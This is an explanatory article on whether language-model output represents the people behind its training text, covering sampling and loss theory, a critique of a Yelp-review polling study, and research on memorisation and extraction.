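# Memorising, interpolating and extrapolating in language models, and whether generated text represents the people who wrote the training text

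## What is a language model trained to match, and when does its text represent people?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the words so far, it computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. It learns to compute these probabilities from a corpus, the text its developers train it on. By picking one piece after another, it can produce a review, an essay or an answer to a survey question. Most of the corpus is human writing, such as web pages, books, forum posts and news. The training population is the people who wrote it.

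Since the probabilities come from people's writing, researchers have tried to read them as evidence about people. Feldman, Foulds and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Polling Latent Opinions* that a researcher can "poll" a model much as a pollster calls a random sample of a population. In a larger literature, researchers now practise silicon sampling, in which they collect a model's answers to many persona prompts (instructions to answer as a person with stated traits, such as age, education and party) and treat the answers as a survey sample. The idea has a mathematical basis, but it is easy to overstate because the mathematics covers only a perfect learner and a way of generating text that hardly anyone uses.

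### Predicting the next token

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, gives the example of "This is preposterous!", which a model might receive as six tokens, with "preposterous" split into "prepo", "ster" and "ous". A model has a fixed vocabulary, generally of between 30,000 and 250,000 tokens.

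At every step the model turns the text so far into one raw score per token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can usually change. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to one. The software draws a token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

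Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give an example with four options whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature (T) of 1, the top option has a probability of 0.637 and the bottom one 0.019. Lowering T to 0.5 changes these to 0.869 and 0.001, and raising it to 2 changes them to 0.453 and 0.079. A higher temperature therefore makes the choices more varied. As T approaches zero, the top option's probability approaches 1, and the procedure becomes "greedy" decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Two other common settings remove unlikely options before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

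In pretraining, a model learns only to predict the next token of documents, and the result is a base model (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023, *SoK*). Developers then train it on prompts paired with good responses. After that, human labellers rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and reinforcement learning shifts the first model towards answers that would be rated highly. Post-training is all training after pretraining, and it turns a base model into an assistant such as ChatGPT. Fine-tuning is a wider term for further training of any existing model on a smaller, chosen set of text or answers. For example, a researcher can fine-tune a base model on one community's posts without turning it into an assistant.

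### The training loss

During pretraining, the software checks how much probability the model gave to each token that came next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise that probability. This reduces the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is one bit for a token that the model gave a probability of one half, and three bits for a token at one eighth.

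Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a document gives the probability of the whole document, so adding up the token losses gives the loss on the document. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, write its expected value as a sum of two terms:

loss = H(D) + KL(D ‖ M)

D is the distribution of documents in the corpus and M is the distribution of documents that the model would generate. H(D) is the entropy of the corpus, the unpredictability in the text itself. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) traces it to the many choices that human writers have for the next word, and no model, however good, can get below it. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from corpus to model:

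KL(D ‖ M) = Σₓ D(x) log( D(x) / M(x) )

It is the extra loss from using the model's probabilities instead of the corpus's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when M and D are the same distribution. The loss therefore reaches its minimum only if the model generates each document at the same frequency as it appears in the corpus.

Pretraining favours matching the proportions of answers in the corpus over being confident in the most common one. This matters for opinions because a pollster wants the right proportions too. Suppose that a question in the corpus is followed by "yes" 60% of the time and by "no" 40% of the time. A model that gives the two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.97 bits on the answer, all of which is entropy. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 also makes "yes" the more likely answer, but its loss is 1.42 bits, and the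 additional 0.45 is the divergence. A model that gave "no" a probability of zero would have an infinite loss.

Temperature 1 leaves those proportions unchanged, because applying a temperature T is equivalent to raising each learned probability to the power 1/T and rescaling (*Improving Diversity in Language Models*, 2025). A perfect learner, sampled token by token at temperature 1, would therefore reproduce the corpus distribution, and over many draws it would answer the 60/40 question "yes" about 60% of the time. At T = 0.5 the same model would give 69/31, and greedy decoding would give "yes" every time. The match at temperature 1 is the main reason to expect generated text to be representative of anybody.

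The loss alone doesn't show how close a real model is to the ideal, because it is the sum of the text's entropy and the model's divergence, and developers don't know how much of it is entropy. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) describes a partial check. The text an accurate model generates should have about as much entropy per token as the model's loss on human text. Trends are easier to interpret, because the entropy of a fixed test text doesn't change, so any fall in the loss on it is a fall in the divergence. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published a series of losses on a fixed text for OpenAI's base models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from this series that the loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, compared with 0.022 a year before. However, the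 test text was OpenAI's own code, which contains few opinions. Even on ordinary prose, the loss is an average over all tokens, so the few tokens that express someone's view of abortion or immigration barely affect it.

### Three steps from people to output

The result above relates a corpus to the model trained on it. A pollster also cares about how people relate to what they write, and how the model relates to the text somebody gets it to produce.

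*From people to text.* D is a distribution of documents rather than people, so someone who posts a hundred times counts a hundred times, while someone who never writes online isn't counted. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) likens the problem to a faulty sampling frame, the list from which a survey draws its respondents. Web corpora lean towards English-speaking, educated and affluent people, and give widely circulated views more weight than views that people voice offline. Better training would not correct this skew, because a model that learned D perfectly would reproduce it, representing its training population's output but misrepresenting the public.

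*From the corpus to the model.* In practice, training stops before a model reaches the minimum possible loss, and the remaining mismatch with the corpus may be larger for some kinds of text than for others. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) tests the match directly for word pairs like "salt and pepper", comparing how often corpora in several languages use each order with the probabilities that models give them. The match was partial and varied a good deal by language. The preferences of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, mostly matched the right language best, but they also correlated substantially with those of other languages, so the model smoothed over differences between languages. When writers nearly always use one order, a model can do well just by learning that order. Opinions are often harder, because both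 answers are common and the model has to learn the exact split.

The guarantee holds for a base model at temperature 1 with no tokens cut off, but people depart from these settings for practical reasons. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced top-p sampling, found that pure sampling from the models of its day gave degenerate text. The vocabulary has a long tail of very improbable tokens whose probabilities are unreliable, and a long passage will eventually include one. The paper also found that greedy-style and top-k decoding gave text that was too probable and less varied than human writing. Top-p, top-k and greedy-style decoding all give up some fidelity to the learned distribution to produce readable text.

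Post-training is a bigger departure because it changes the model itself. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage, which teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. So even an excellent pretraining loss does not show how much an assistant's answers vary. They can vary very little. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), an instruction-tuned model asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100 returned 42 in 78% of calls.

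A model's output also depends on the prompt. A base model given a survey question produces what tends to follow such a question in the corpus, which may be a list of answer options, a news report on the results or a partisan's essay. The loss does not specifically train it to give the reply of a randomly chosen person. Persona prompts are meant to steer the model towards the relevant part of the corpus, but experiments are needed to show whether they do.

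### Four levels of representation

Researchers test whether generated answers are representative by comparing them with human answers at four levels: the average answer, the full distribution of answers, the differences between subgroups, and how a person's answers to different questions relate to each other. A model can pass at one level and fail badly at another.

The total-variation distance is a convenient measure of how much two distributions differ. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares, so it is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. Suppose the 60/40 question is now a survey of real people, and a model answers "yes" every time. Each reply matches the majority, but the human shares are 0.6 and 0.4 and the model's are 1 and 0, so the distance is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. Two in five of the model's replies would have to change to match the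 human shares, because the model never gives the "no" answer that 40% of people gave.

Comparing averages can be even more misleading. If half the population answers 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, the other half answers 5, and the model always answers 3, the averages are identical but the total-variation distance is 1, the maximum possible.

A model can match the overall distribution and still be wrong about who holds which view. Suppose the 60% comes from two groups of equal size, one with 90% saying "yes" and the other with 30%. A model that generates a 60/40 split for both groups matches the whole population exactly but is off by a distance of 0.3 for each group. Suppose also that the survey has another question that splits 60/40, and that the same people say "yes" to both. If a model draws the two answers independently, 48% of its simulated respondents will say "yes" to one and "no" to the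 other, a combination that no real respondent gave. These errors are acceptable if the aim is only to predict a referendum, but not if it is to find out which voters a new policy would win over.

In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) describe matching the distribution of human answers to each question separately as "a low bar". They compared two ways of making a small model answer like ten groups in the World Values Survey, an international study of social and political values: persona prompts, and fine-tuning on Reddit posts from forums for each group. Fine-tuning came closer to the human distributions. Persona prompts came slightly closer to the human correlations between questions, but neither method matched them. The correlations were computed from each group's average answers, so they measure how views vary together across groups, not across individual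 respondents.

*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) measures how well simulated survey samples cover individual people. It treats each respondent as a list of answers to 100 questions and measures the distance from real respondents to the nearest simulated one. It divides this by the distance from real respondents to the nearest other real one, taking the 95th percentile in both cases. A ratio of 1 means that the simulated sample covers people as well as a second human sample would. Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on American respondents to the World Values Survey, and between 1.28 and 1.37 on the American National Election Studies, a survey of voters. A crude baseline did better, scoring 1.16 and 1.25, even though it drew each answer independently from the human percentages and so kept no links between answers. The comparison is somewhat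 unfair to the models, since the baseline had access to data from the respondents it was meant to imitate. With larger models and more reasoning, some scores came close to the baseline's or fell below it, but none beat a statistical model that also kept the links between pairs of questions.

### Why the mode of generation matters

The argument from the loss has a problem, because a corpus is finite. The model that fits a finite corpus best would recite its documents, each as often as it occurs, and generate nothing else. Such a model would be perfectly representative but useless for polling, because a researcher could learn nothing from it that was not already in the corpus. A pollster wants a model that has learned the pattern behind the documents and can apply it to a question nobody in the corpus was asked.

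A language model memorises when it reproduces particular training text, or its exact pattern, because that text occurred in training. It interpolates when it produces new text within the range the training text covers. It extrapolates when it produces correct or fitting text on matters outside that range, which researchers define in several competing ways.

The usefulness of a correct percentage from a model depends on whether the model memorised, interpolated or extrapolated it. If the corpus contained a published poll and the model repeats it, the match is no evidence that the model can predict opinion, and looking up the poll would have been easier. If people in the corpus wrote a lot about the subject but never answered this particular question, a model that interpolates may combine scattered remarks that a keyword search would miss. If nobody had proposed the policy when the corpus was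 made, the model has to extrapolate, and only a new survey can show whether its answer is accurate.

The cases are hard to distinguish by looking only at a model's output. Hartmann and colleagues roughly define memorisation as learning with little generalisation, and concede that no clear line separates memorisation from generalisation. They also point out that one cannot tell from a correct answer to a factual question whether the model recalled it, reasoned its way to it, or made it up and happened to be right.

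## What happened when a model was trained on restaurant reviews and then polled?

In *Analyzing COVID-19 Tweets with Transformer-based Language Models* (2021), researchers polled a GPT model by fine-tuning it on tweets about the pandemic and treating its responses to chosen prompts as evidence of what Twitter users believed. Such a poll is hard to check, because a tweet comes with no separate record of its writer's opinion. On Yelp, a site where customers review businesses, each review comes with a rating of one to five stars. Feldman and colleagues later used these ratings to test whether polling a model gives the right answers.

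The team used the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. It had 117 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. (Hugging Face, which distributes the model, now puts the count at 124 million.) GPT-3, more than a thousand times larger, was available by 2022, but the small model let the team fine-tune 48 versions at two to three hours each on a single graphics card. GPT-2 is also a base model, so post-training could not distort the results.

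The corpora came from 1,795,036 reviews of restaurants serving American food, the largest cuisine category in Yelp's public dataset. The ten US cities with the most reviews in the current version of the dataset include Tucson, Reno and Santa Barbara but not New York, Los Angeles or Chicago, according to *Origins of City Reputation* (2026). Even a perfect result would have described people who review restaurants in the places Yelp chose to include, rather than American diners in general.

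### Three modes and an invented bird

Feldman and colleagues name all three modes of generation, and illustrate interpolation and extrapolation with a GPT-3 passage about the "Floober", a flightless bird that doesn't exist. According to the passage, the Floober lives in semi-arid Africa and is a cousin of the ostrich in the family Struthionidae, and explorers named it after the sound it made.

The authors count the African zoology as interpolation and the step from "Floober" and "ostrich" to Struthionidae as extrapolation. The second label is doubtful because plenty of text correctly places ostriches in the Struthionidae, so the model only had to attach a familiar fact to a new name. Floobers are also invented, so there are no facts about them for the passage to get right. The authors point out that the passage does get some real history wrong. It credits Thomas Burchell with discovering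 Burchell's zebra, but William John Burchell first described the animal for science.

### Reproducing the ratings

For the memorisation test, the team trained models on lines that contained only a review's star rating and its numbers of "useful", "funny" and "cool" votes, always in the same format. Models trained on 6,000 to 25,000 lines sometimes garbled the format, but those trained on 50,000 or more made no formatting errors. The correlation between generated and real numbers rose from 0.36 at 6,000 lines to 0.96 at 50,000 and 0.99 at 100,000. (The paper prints these values with percent signs, but they make sense only as fractions.) The correlation fell to 0.98 at 200,000 lines. The team attributed this to overfitting, but a drop of 0.01 could easily be chance.

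Only the format is clearly a case of memorisation. A model can get the proportions of the ratings right without recalling any particular line, and the training loss favours doing so. The format was also useful. The team put similar labels around the full reviews, with "review:" before the text and "stars:" before the rating, so that software could separate the two in the generated output. Garbled labels were a sign that a model needed more training.

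The interpolation test used full reviews. The team fine-tuned GPT-2 on 50,000 of them, with six passes through the corpus, and then generated 10,000 reviews from the prompt "review:". They discarded 772 that were too long to reach a star rating, which left 9,228. The distribution of stars in these correlated with the real one at 99.6%. For GPT-2 before fine-tuning, the correlation was 47.86%, and most of its ratings were four stars, whereas real reviewers most often gave five. The two correlations aren't fully comparable, because the original model needed a different prompt and sometimes rated restaurants out of ten, so the team had to convert its scores.

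A correlation of 99.6% over five numbers is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose real reviewers gave one to five stars in shares of 10, 10, 15, 25 and 40%, and a model's generated shares were 15, 15, 17.5, 22.5 and 30%. The correlation would be perfect, but the total-variation distance would be 0.125, so one in eight generated ratings would have to change to match the real shares.

Other figures in the paper suggest that the fine-tuned model did drift in this way. The team ran Flair, a program that labels text as positive or negative, on the generated reviews and on 10,000 real ones. It labelled 75% of the generated reviews positive, against 66% of the real ones. Weighting the paper's average star ratings for positive and negative reviews by these shares gives an overall average of 3.98 stars for the generated reviews and 3.71 for the real ones. The authors call the two sets nearly identical,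 and the average rating of positive reviews was almost the same, at 4.45 and 4.44, but the model generated too many positive reviews.

The discarded reviews might explain some of the excess. In a regression on 1.1 million Yelp reviews, the blogger minimaxir (2014) found that longer reviews tended to have fewer stars once the numbers of positive and negative words were held fixed, so discarding overlong reviews could have raised the positive share. But even if all 772 discarded reviews had been negative, the positive share would still have been 69%, so they can't explain all of the excess. Decoding is another possible cause. The paper doesn't report the temperature, but a temperature below 1 would make common choices, such as praise on Yelp, more common. *DACTYL* (2025) cites an earlier collection of machine-written text with a similar tilt, in which about 40% of the generated Yelp reviews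 were positive, compared with 30% of the human ones.

The paper doesn't report a search for generated reviews that were copied from the corpus. The model made six passes through 50,000 reviews in training, so it may have recited some of them, and recited reviews would match the real ratings without any interpolation.

### "No vegetarian options"

An opinion poll needs answers that depend on the question, but the generated reviews did not match the real ones when the team started them with the words "No vegetarian options". In the real data, 45 of the 75 reviews containing this phrase had one or two stars. The generated reviews were mostly favourable, and their star distribution had a correlation of −63% with the real one.

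The opposite prompt, "Many vegetarian options", also produced the wrong ratings, though the error was less visible. Real reviews with that phrase most often gave five stars, while the generated ones most often gave four. Four stars was also the most common rating in generated reviews that began with "No vegetarian options", and in those from GPT-2 before fine-tuning. Switching between the two prompts barely affected the rating. The generated reviews were overwhelmingly one-star only when the prompt called the whole place terrible, the food "crap" and the staff terrible.

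The team then trained a model on a corpus with equal numbers of reviews at each star rating. This should have solved the problem if the mix of ratings in the fine-tuning corpus had caused it, but the prompt "No vegetarian options" still produced too many positive reviews. Feldman and colleagues suspect that GPT-2's original bias persisted after fine-tuning, so that many prompts lead to three, four or five stars and few lead to one or two.

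Another possible explanation is that the model has difficulty with the word "no". The authors warn that models handle negation badly. For example, models asked to complete a sentence about who did *not* develop the theory of relativity often answer "Albert Einstein". Much larger models still have this weakness. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and added a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that open-weight models contain components that process negation correctly, but that attention in the late layers promotes simple shortcuts. Disabling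 that attention made the answers much more accurate. A model may therefore have learned what people say about restaurants with no vegetarian options and still generate something else.

The comparison may also have been slightly biased against the model. The generated reviews opened with the phrase, whereas the real ones contained it anywhere, and customers who open with a complaint may differ from those who mention it in passing.

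Training five separate models, each on 50,000 reviews with the same star rating, finally worked. The share of positive reviews from each model then correlated with the real share at 99.97%. The authors attribute this to each star rating representing a distinct linguistic population. Research summarised by Wei in *Narrative framing in restaurant reviews* independently supports this for one-star reviews, which overwhelmingly tell stories of traumatic experiences and contain little about the food. The generated text was still somewhat milder than the real text. Measured with a standard word-count dictionary, generated one-star reviews had about 25% fewer negative-emotion words than real ones, and generated five-star reviews had 12% fewer positive-emotion words.

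However, the 99.97% figure comes from an easy test. In the paper's counts of real reviews that mention vegetarian options, the positive share is 0% at one star, 2% at two, 41% at three, 92% at four and 97% at five. Someone who had never read a review and guessed 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% would get a 96% correlation with those shares.

The poll is meant to find out how customers rate a restaurant when they find no vegetarian options. Using five separate models also changes this question, because the pollster has to set the mix of ratings beforehand by deciding how many reviews to take from each model.

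### Sample size and the headline result

For the extrapolation test, the team removed every review containing "vegetarian options" from the corpora and trained the per-star models again. They then prompted these models with "no", "some", "several" and "many" vegetarian options. The headline comparison covers three-star reviews only, a sensible choice given that the answer is nearly certain at one and five stars. The ground truth is the 97 real three-star reviews that contain one of the four phrases, of which the paper gives 40.25% as positive. (Its own counts, 40 positive and 57 negative, give 41.2%.)

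Positive reviews made up 40.71% of the output from the model that had seen the phrase in fine-tuning, and 37.58% from the model that hadn't. As a baseline, the team drew small random samples from the 97 real reviews, to imitate a researcher who finds only a handful by keyword search. They repeated every draw 1,000 times and averaged the errors, which ranged from 9.16% to 20.01%. The errors for the two models were 1.89% and 3.88%. The team concludes that when real reviews are sparse, polling the model is more accurate than searching for them, even if the model never trained on the subject.

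But each draw from a model contained 1,000 reviews, and each draw of real reviews contained 8, 18 or 26. Small samples have large errors whatever they are samples of, and the size of those errors is easy to predict. As SUNY Cortland's *Population and Sample Proportion* sets out, the standard error of a proportion is

σ = √( p(1 − p) / n ) × √( (N − n) / (N − 1) )

Here p is the true proportion, n is the sample size and N is the population size, which is 97 here. The second factor shrinks the error when the sample is a large part of the population. The paper's error measure is the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared errors in the positive and negative shares. The two shares are always wrong by the same amount, so it equals √2 times the size of the error in the positive share. For a bell-shaped distribution, the average size of that error is about 0.8σ, so the expected L2 error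 is about 1.13σ.

With 8 reviews, the first factor is √(0.4025 × 0.5975 / 8), or 17.3 percentage points. The second factor reduces this to 16.7, and multiplying by 1.13 gives 18.8. The same calculation works for the other samples. For the models, N is effectively unlimited, so the second factor is effectively 1.

| Source of reviews | Reviews per draw | Reported error (%) | Error expected from sample size alone (%) |
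|---|---|---|---|
| Real reviews | 8 | 20.01 | 18.8 |
| Real reviews | 18 | 11.78 | 11.8 |
| Real reviews | 26 | 9.16 | 9.3 |
| Model trained with the phrase | 1,000 | 1.89 | 1.75 |
| Model trained without the phrase | 1,000 | 3.88 | 1.75 |

Sample size accounts for nearly all the error of the real samples. It also accounts for most of the first model's error, because even 1,000 reviews from a perfect source would have had an error of about 1.75. The comparison is therefore mostly between large samples and small ones. If 1,000 real reviews had been available, they would have done as well as the better model, and about 200 would have matched the model trained without the phrase. An error of 20% is also easy to beat, because guessing "half positive, half negative" without reading anything gives an error of 13.8%.

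The 3.88% is the only informative number. It is well above what we would expect from the sample size because this model's positive share was 2.7 points too low, and generating more reviews would not fix that. Somebody with only eight real reviews would do well to accept a bias this small, since it would replace a typical error several times larger. But they would have no way of knowing that the bias was 2.7 points and not 20.

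The 97 reviews also don't give a very precise estimate of the real share. If they are a sample of what three-star reviewers might write on the subject, their standard error is 5 points, and the real share could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 50%. Both models fall inside that range, so we can't tell from the data which of them was closer, or whether removing the phrase did any harm.

A more useful baseline would have been the positive share among all three-star reviews of American restaurants, which can be computed without a model. Perhaps the models generated typical three-star reviews whatever the prompt, and about 40% of such reviews are positive. The pooled result can't rule this out. Within the 97 reviews, the positive share varies by phrase, from 4 of 17 for "no vegetarian options" to 8 of 14 for "some", and a model could match the total while missing these differences. Because "no"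 had caused trouble earlier, a separate result for each phrase would have been more useful than the total.

### Whether the subject was really missing

Feldman and colleagues describe the second model as having trained on no reviews related to vegetarian options, but they removed only reviews containing the phrase "vegetarian options". A review that mentions a vegan menu, a single "vegetarian option" or a group of vegetarians would have stayed in. One of the generated reviews printed in the paper praises a veggie burger without using the phrase.

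The model had probably seen the phrase before fine-tuning anyway. GPT-2 was first trained on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages linked on Reddit, according to Microsoft's published description of the model. The team removed nothing from that text.

Later work shows that removing an exact string from the training data can achieve little. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, found passages that a model could complete word for word, deleted every exact copy from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Many had near-duplicates or overlapping fragments in the remaining text, and others followed a pattern simple enough for the model to continue without having seen the passage. When a stricter filter also removed partial matches, the figure fell to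 about 1%. A model needs far less help from its training data to get the tone of a restaurant review right than to complete a passage word for word, so the reviews left in the Yelp corpora were probably more than enough.

This evidence suggests that the model interpolated. Its training data covered vegetarian food, long and short menus, and disappointed customers, and the prompt combined these in a phrase missing from the fine-tuning corpus. The paper comes close to saying this when it describes the model as "extrapolating between the rest of the reviews". A stricter test of extrapolation would withhold the whole subject from both pretraining and fine-tuning. Interpolation may be all a pollster needs for many questions, but it does not support the paper's stronger claim that a model can answer questions about changed conditions, such as a new phase of the COVID-19 pandemic.

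### Outliers and individuals

The authors are more careful about how to use the method than about how well it works. They advise researchers to rely on statistics over many generated texts, because any single text may be wrong. They also advise them to expect small changes in the prompt to shift the results.

They also expect a model to miss unusual people, because training compresses a large corpus into a limited set of parameters, which they think will "inevitably fail to capture outlier behaviors". That may not matter to a restaurant chain, but political pollsters often most want to find small groups with unusual views.

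Feldman and colleagues warn most strongly against basing predictions about individuals on generated text, which they say would be extremely dangerous. The text reflects general habits of language, and no particular person holds the views in it. A researcher who prompts a model with someone's quotations may get statements that the person never made and would find abhorrent. Feldman and colleagues name law enforcement and employment screening as areas where people already use algorithms to judge individuals. Their next step was to train models on tweets about COVID-19 from left-wing, right-wing and other groups.

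## How much generated text is memorised?

Searching the generated text for copied reviews would not have been enough to show how much Feldman and colleagues' model had memorised. People repeat each other's phrases, so a generated review containing "the service was slow" may not be copied from any particular customer's review. A model can also memorise a review without ever outputting it.

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction. A model has memorised a piece of training text if its parameters encode that text in some form, and the text is extracted when the model reproduces it in its output. Researchers mostly measure memorisation by counting extracted text, which leaves out anything the model has stored but does not output.

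### Copying in ordinary output

The simplest measure is the share of freely generated text that also occurs in the corpus. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2023) compared four models, including GPT-2, with human-written text of the same kind. The models' short word sequences were less novel than those in the human text, but their overall sentence structures were at least as novel. The models therefore did more than put new words into stored sentences, but they sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words.

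In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) repeated the count of word sequences on a corpus about 30 times larger. They used the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and emails that was the training data for a family of open models named Pythia. For comparison, they used Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the Pile was complete.

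| Length of sequence | New in text from the largest Pythia model | New in human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

Most of the generated text was therefore new, but the model repeated ten-token sequences from its corpus more than three times as often as people did. Larger models copied more than smaller ones, and models copied more at low temperatures. At a temperature of 0.5, only 71% of ten-token sequences were new. Lowering the temperature to get cleaner text therefore increases copying as well as reducing variety. Many of the copied passages were boilerplate, such as a software licence that occurs 45,000 times in the Pile.

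Counting exact matches has an obvious gap, since a close paraphrase of a training document passes as new text.

### Prompting with the true opening

Free generation also reveals little of what a model has stored. An early search through GPT-2's output found only 600 memorised passages from a 40-gigabyte corpus. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found far more by giving models the opening of a training passage and checking whether they continued it word for word. The paper defines a string s as extractable with k tokens of context if the corpus contains a k-token string p directly followed by s, and the model produces s when prompted with p under greedy decoding. By this measure, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of the Pile.

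In the study, memorisation rose with model size, repetition in the corpus and prompt length. Each relationship was roughly logarithmic. For example, a tenfold increase in model size added about 19 percentage points to the share of passages the model could complete. The largest model completed 33% of the test passages when given the first 50 tokens, and 65% when given the first 450. The sample deliberately over-represented repeated passages, so these percentages show how memorisation changes with each factor but cannot be used to estimate how common it is.

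Carlini and colleagues also checked whether larger models were just better at guessing. They gave the same openings to GPT-2, which was trained on a different corpus. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, while a model of similar size trained on the Pile completed 40%. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Memory accounts for most of the difference between the two models, but about one in seven of the apparently memorised passages may have needed no memory of the Pile.

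### Ruling out good prediction

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, include this kind of control in their definition by counting a passage as memorised only if the model gives it a higher probability than comparable text that was not in the corpus. They tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with a public corpus, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. Given a 50-token opening, the model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the older passages. They used the newer passages to set the false-positive rate, which was 1.84%.

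For continuations of 50 tokens, the model reproduced 0.74% of the older passages, and the false-positive rate was 0.04%. That rate came from a single match, which turned out to be text the model had seen in training. Long matches are rarer than short ones but much better evidence of memorisation, so researchers tend to require at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they claim extraction.

Cooper says a recent paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, ignored this convention. The paper reported that models could reproduce as much as 85–90% of a book. However, it counted any five-word match, anywhere in the book, and pooled the matches from generated text about a hundred times as long as the book. Ordinary phrases would cover much of a novel under those rules, and the paper didn't test books the models hadn't seen to measure how much. It also found some unbroken copies of hundreds of words, which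 Cooper accepts as real extraction.

A comparison with unseen text can also reveal memorised passages that a model would almost never output. Cooper and colleagues compared books in the training text of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with later books by the same authors. They concluded that the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. Much of the other memorised text had a tiny probability, though still far higher than that of any passage in the later, unseen book.

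Some researchers doubt that extraction proves memorisation. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, point out that a model can add two numbers correctly without having seen the sum. When they trained small models on a large corpus without duplicates, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. Liu and colleagues' model completed about 40% of the passages deleted from its corpus, which seems to support the same doubt. Cooper and colleagues reply that near-copies of supposedly unseen text often remain in the corpus, and that a valid claim of memorisation needs a comparison with unseen text anyway. The two positions are closer than they sound, because such a comparison would not have shown memorisation in the small models either.

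### Leaving one document out

Counterfactual memorisation measures how much a prediction depends on one document having been in the corpus. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a document x as

mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

Accuracy here is the share of tokens in x for which a model's top prediction is correct. To estimate the averages, the team trained 400 small models for each of three collections of text, each on a random quarter of the collection's documents. Training so many models takes too much compute for the method to be practical with large models.

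One report written entirely in capitals scored 0.65, because models could predict it well only after seeing it. A news story about a suspended student scored 0.28. A stock-market notice built from a template scored 0.04, because models could learn the template from other notices. Among documents with near-duplicates, those with more of them tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.39). Repetition therefore lowers this score while raising the chance of extraction. Even a famous speech that a model can recite perfectly will score close to zero, because leaving out one copy leaves many others in the corpus.

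Zhang and colleagues intended this result, because they distinguish general knowledge from memory of single events and designed the measure to pick out only the latter. Their distinction helps address a common objection to treating recitation as a defect. Someone who can recite a constitution or finish a proverb knows something about the language and its culture, and we wouldn't say they had failed to generalise, since changing the words would be a mistake. The objection is correct about a model's abilities, because a model that recites proverbs may also write good new sentences.

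People quote a constitution to defend it, attack it or teach it, so the number of copies in the training text doesn't show how many people agree with it. If a model answers a question about free speech by reciting the First Amendment, the recitation is accurate, but it is poor evidence of what the people who wrote the training text think about free speech.

### Following the counts

An answer to a survey question may be a single word, and tests on 50-token passages cannot show whether a model remembered "yes". Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, propose a measure that works for short answers. They first pair phrases from a set of questions with phrases of related meaning from the correct answers. For each pair, they then calculate

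P(answer phrase | question phrase) = C(both phrases in the same document) / C(question phrase)

where C is a count in the corpus. Distributional memorisation is the rank correlation between these values and the probabilities that the model gives to the same answer phrases. It is 1 if the two put the phrases in the same order, and around 0 if the orders are unrelated.

Pythia's probabilities followed the counts most closely on trivia questions and less closely on a broad test of school and university subjects. In translation, the two had no significant relationship. Larger models did better on all of these tasks, but their probabilities followed the counts more closely only on trivia. That makes sense because a model has to get trivia answers from the corpus, but it can translate by combining familiar words in new ways.

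The measure is hard to interpret as a contrast between memory and generalisation. Wang and colleagues define generalisation as the opposite of the correlation, so a model that assigned probabilities at random would seem to generalise very well. The measure also compares ranks, not proportions. If a corpus has "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, a model that gives them 90% and 10% still has them in the right order. Following the corpus counts is a problem for polling only when those counts misrepresent people.

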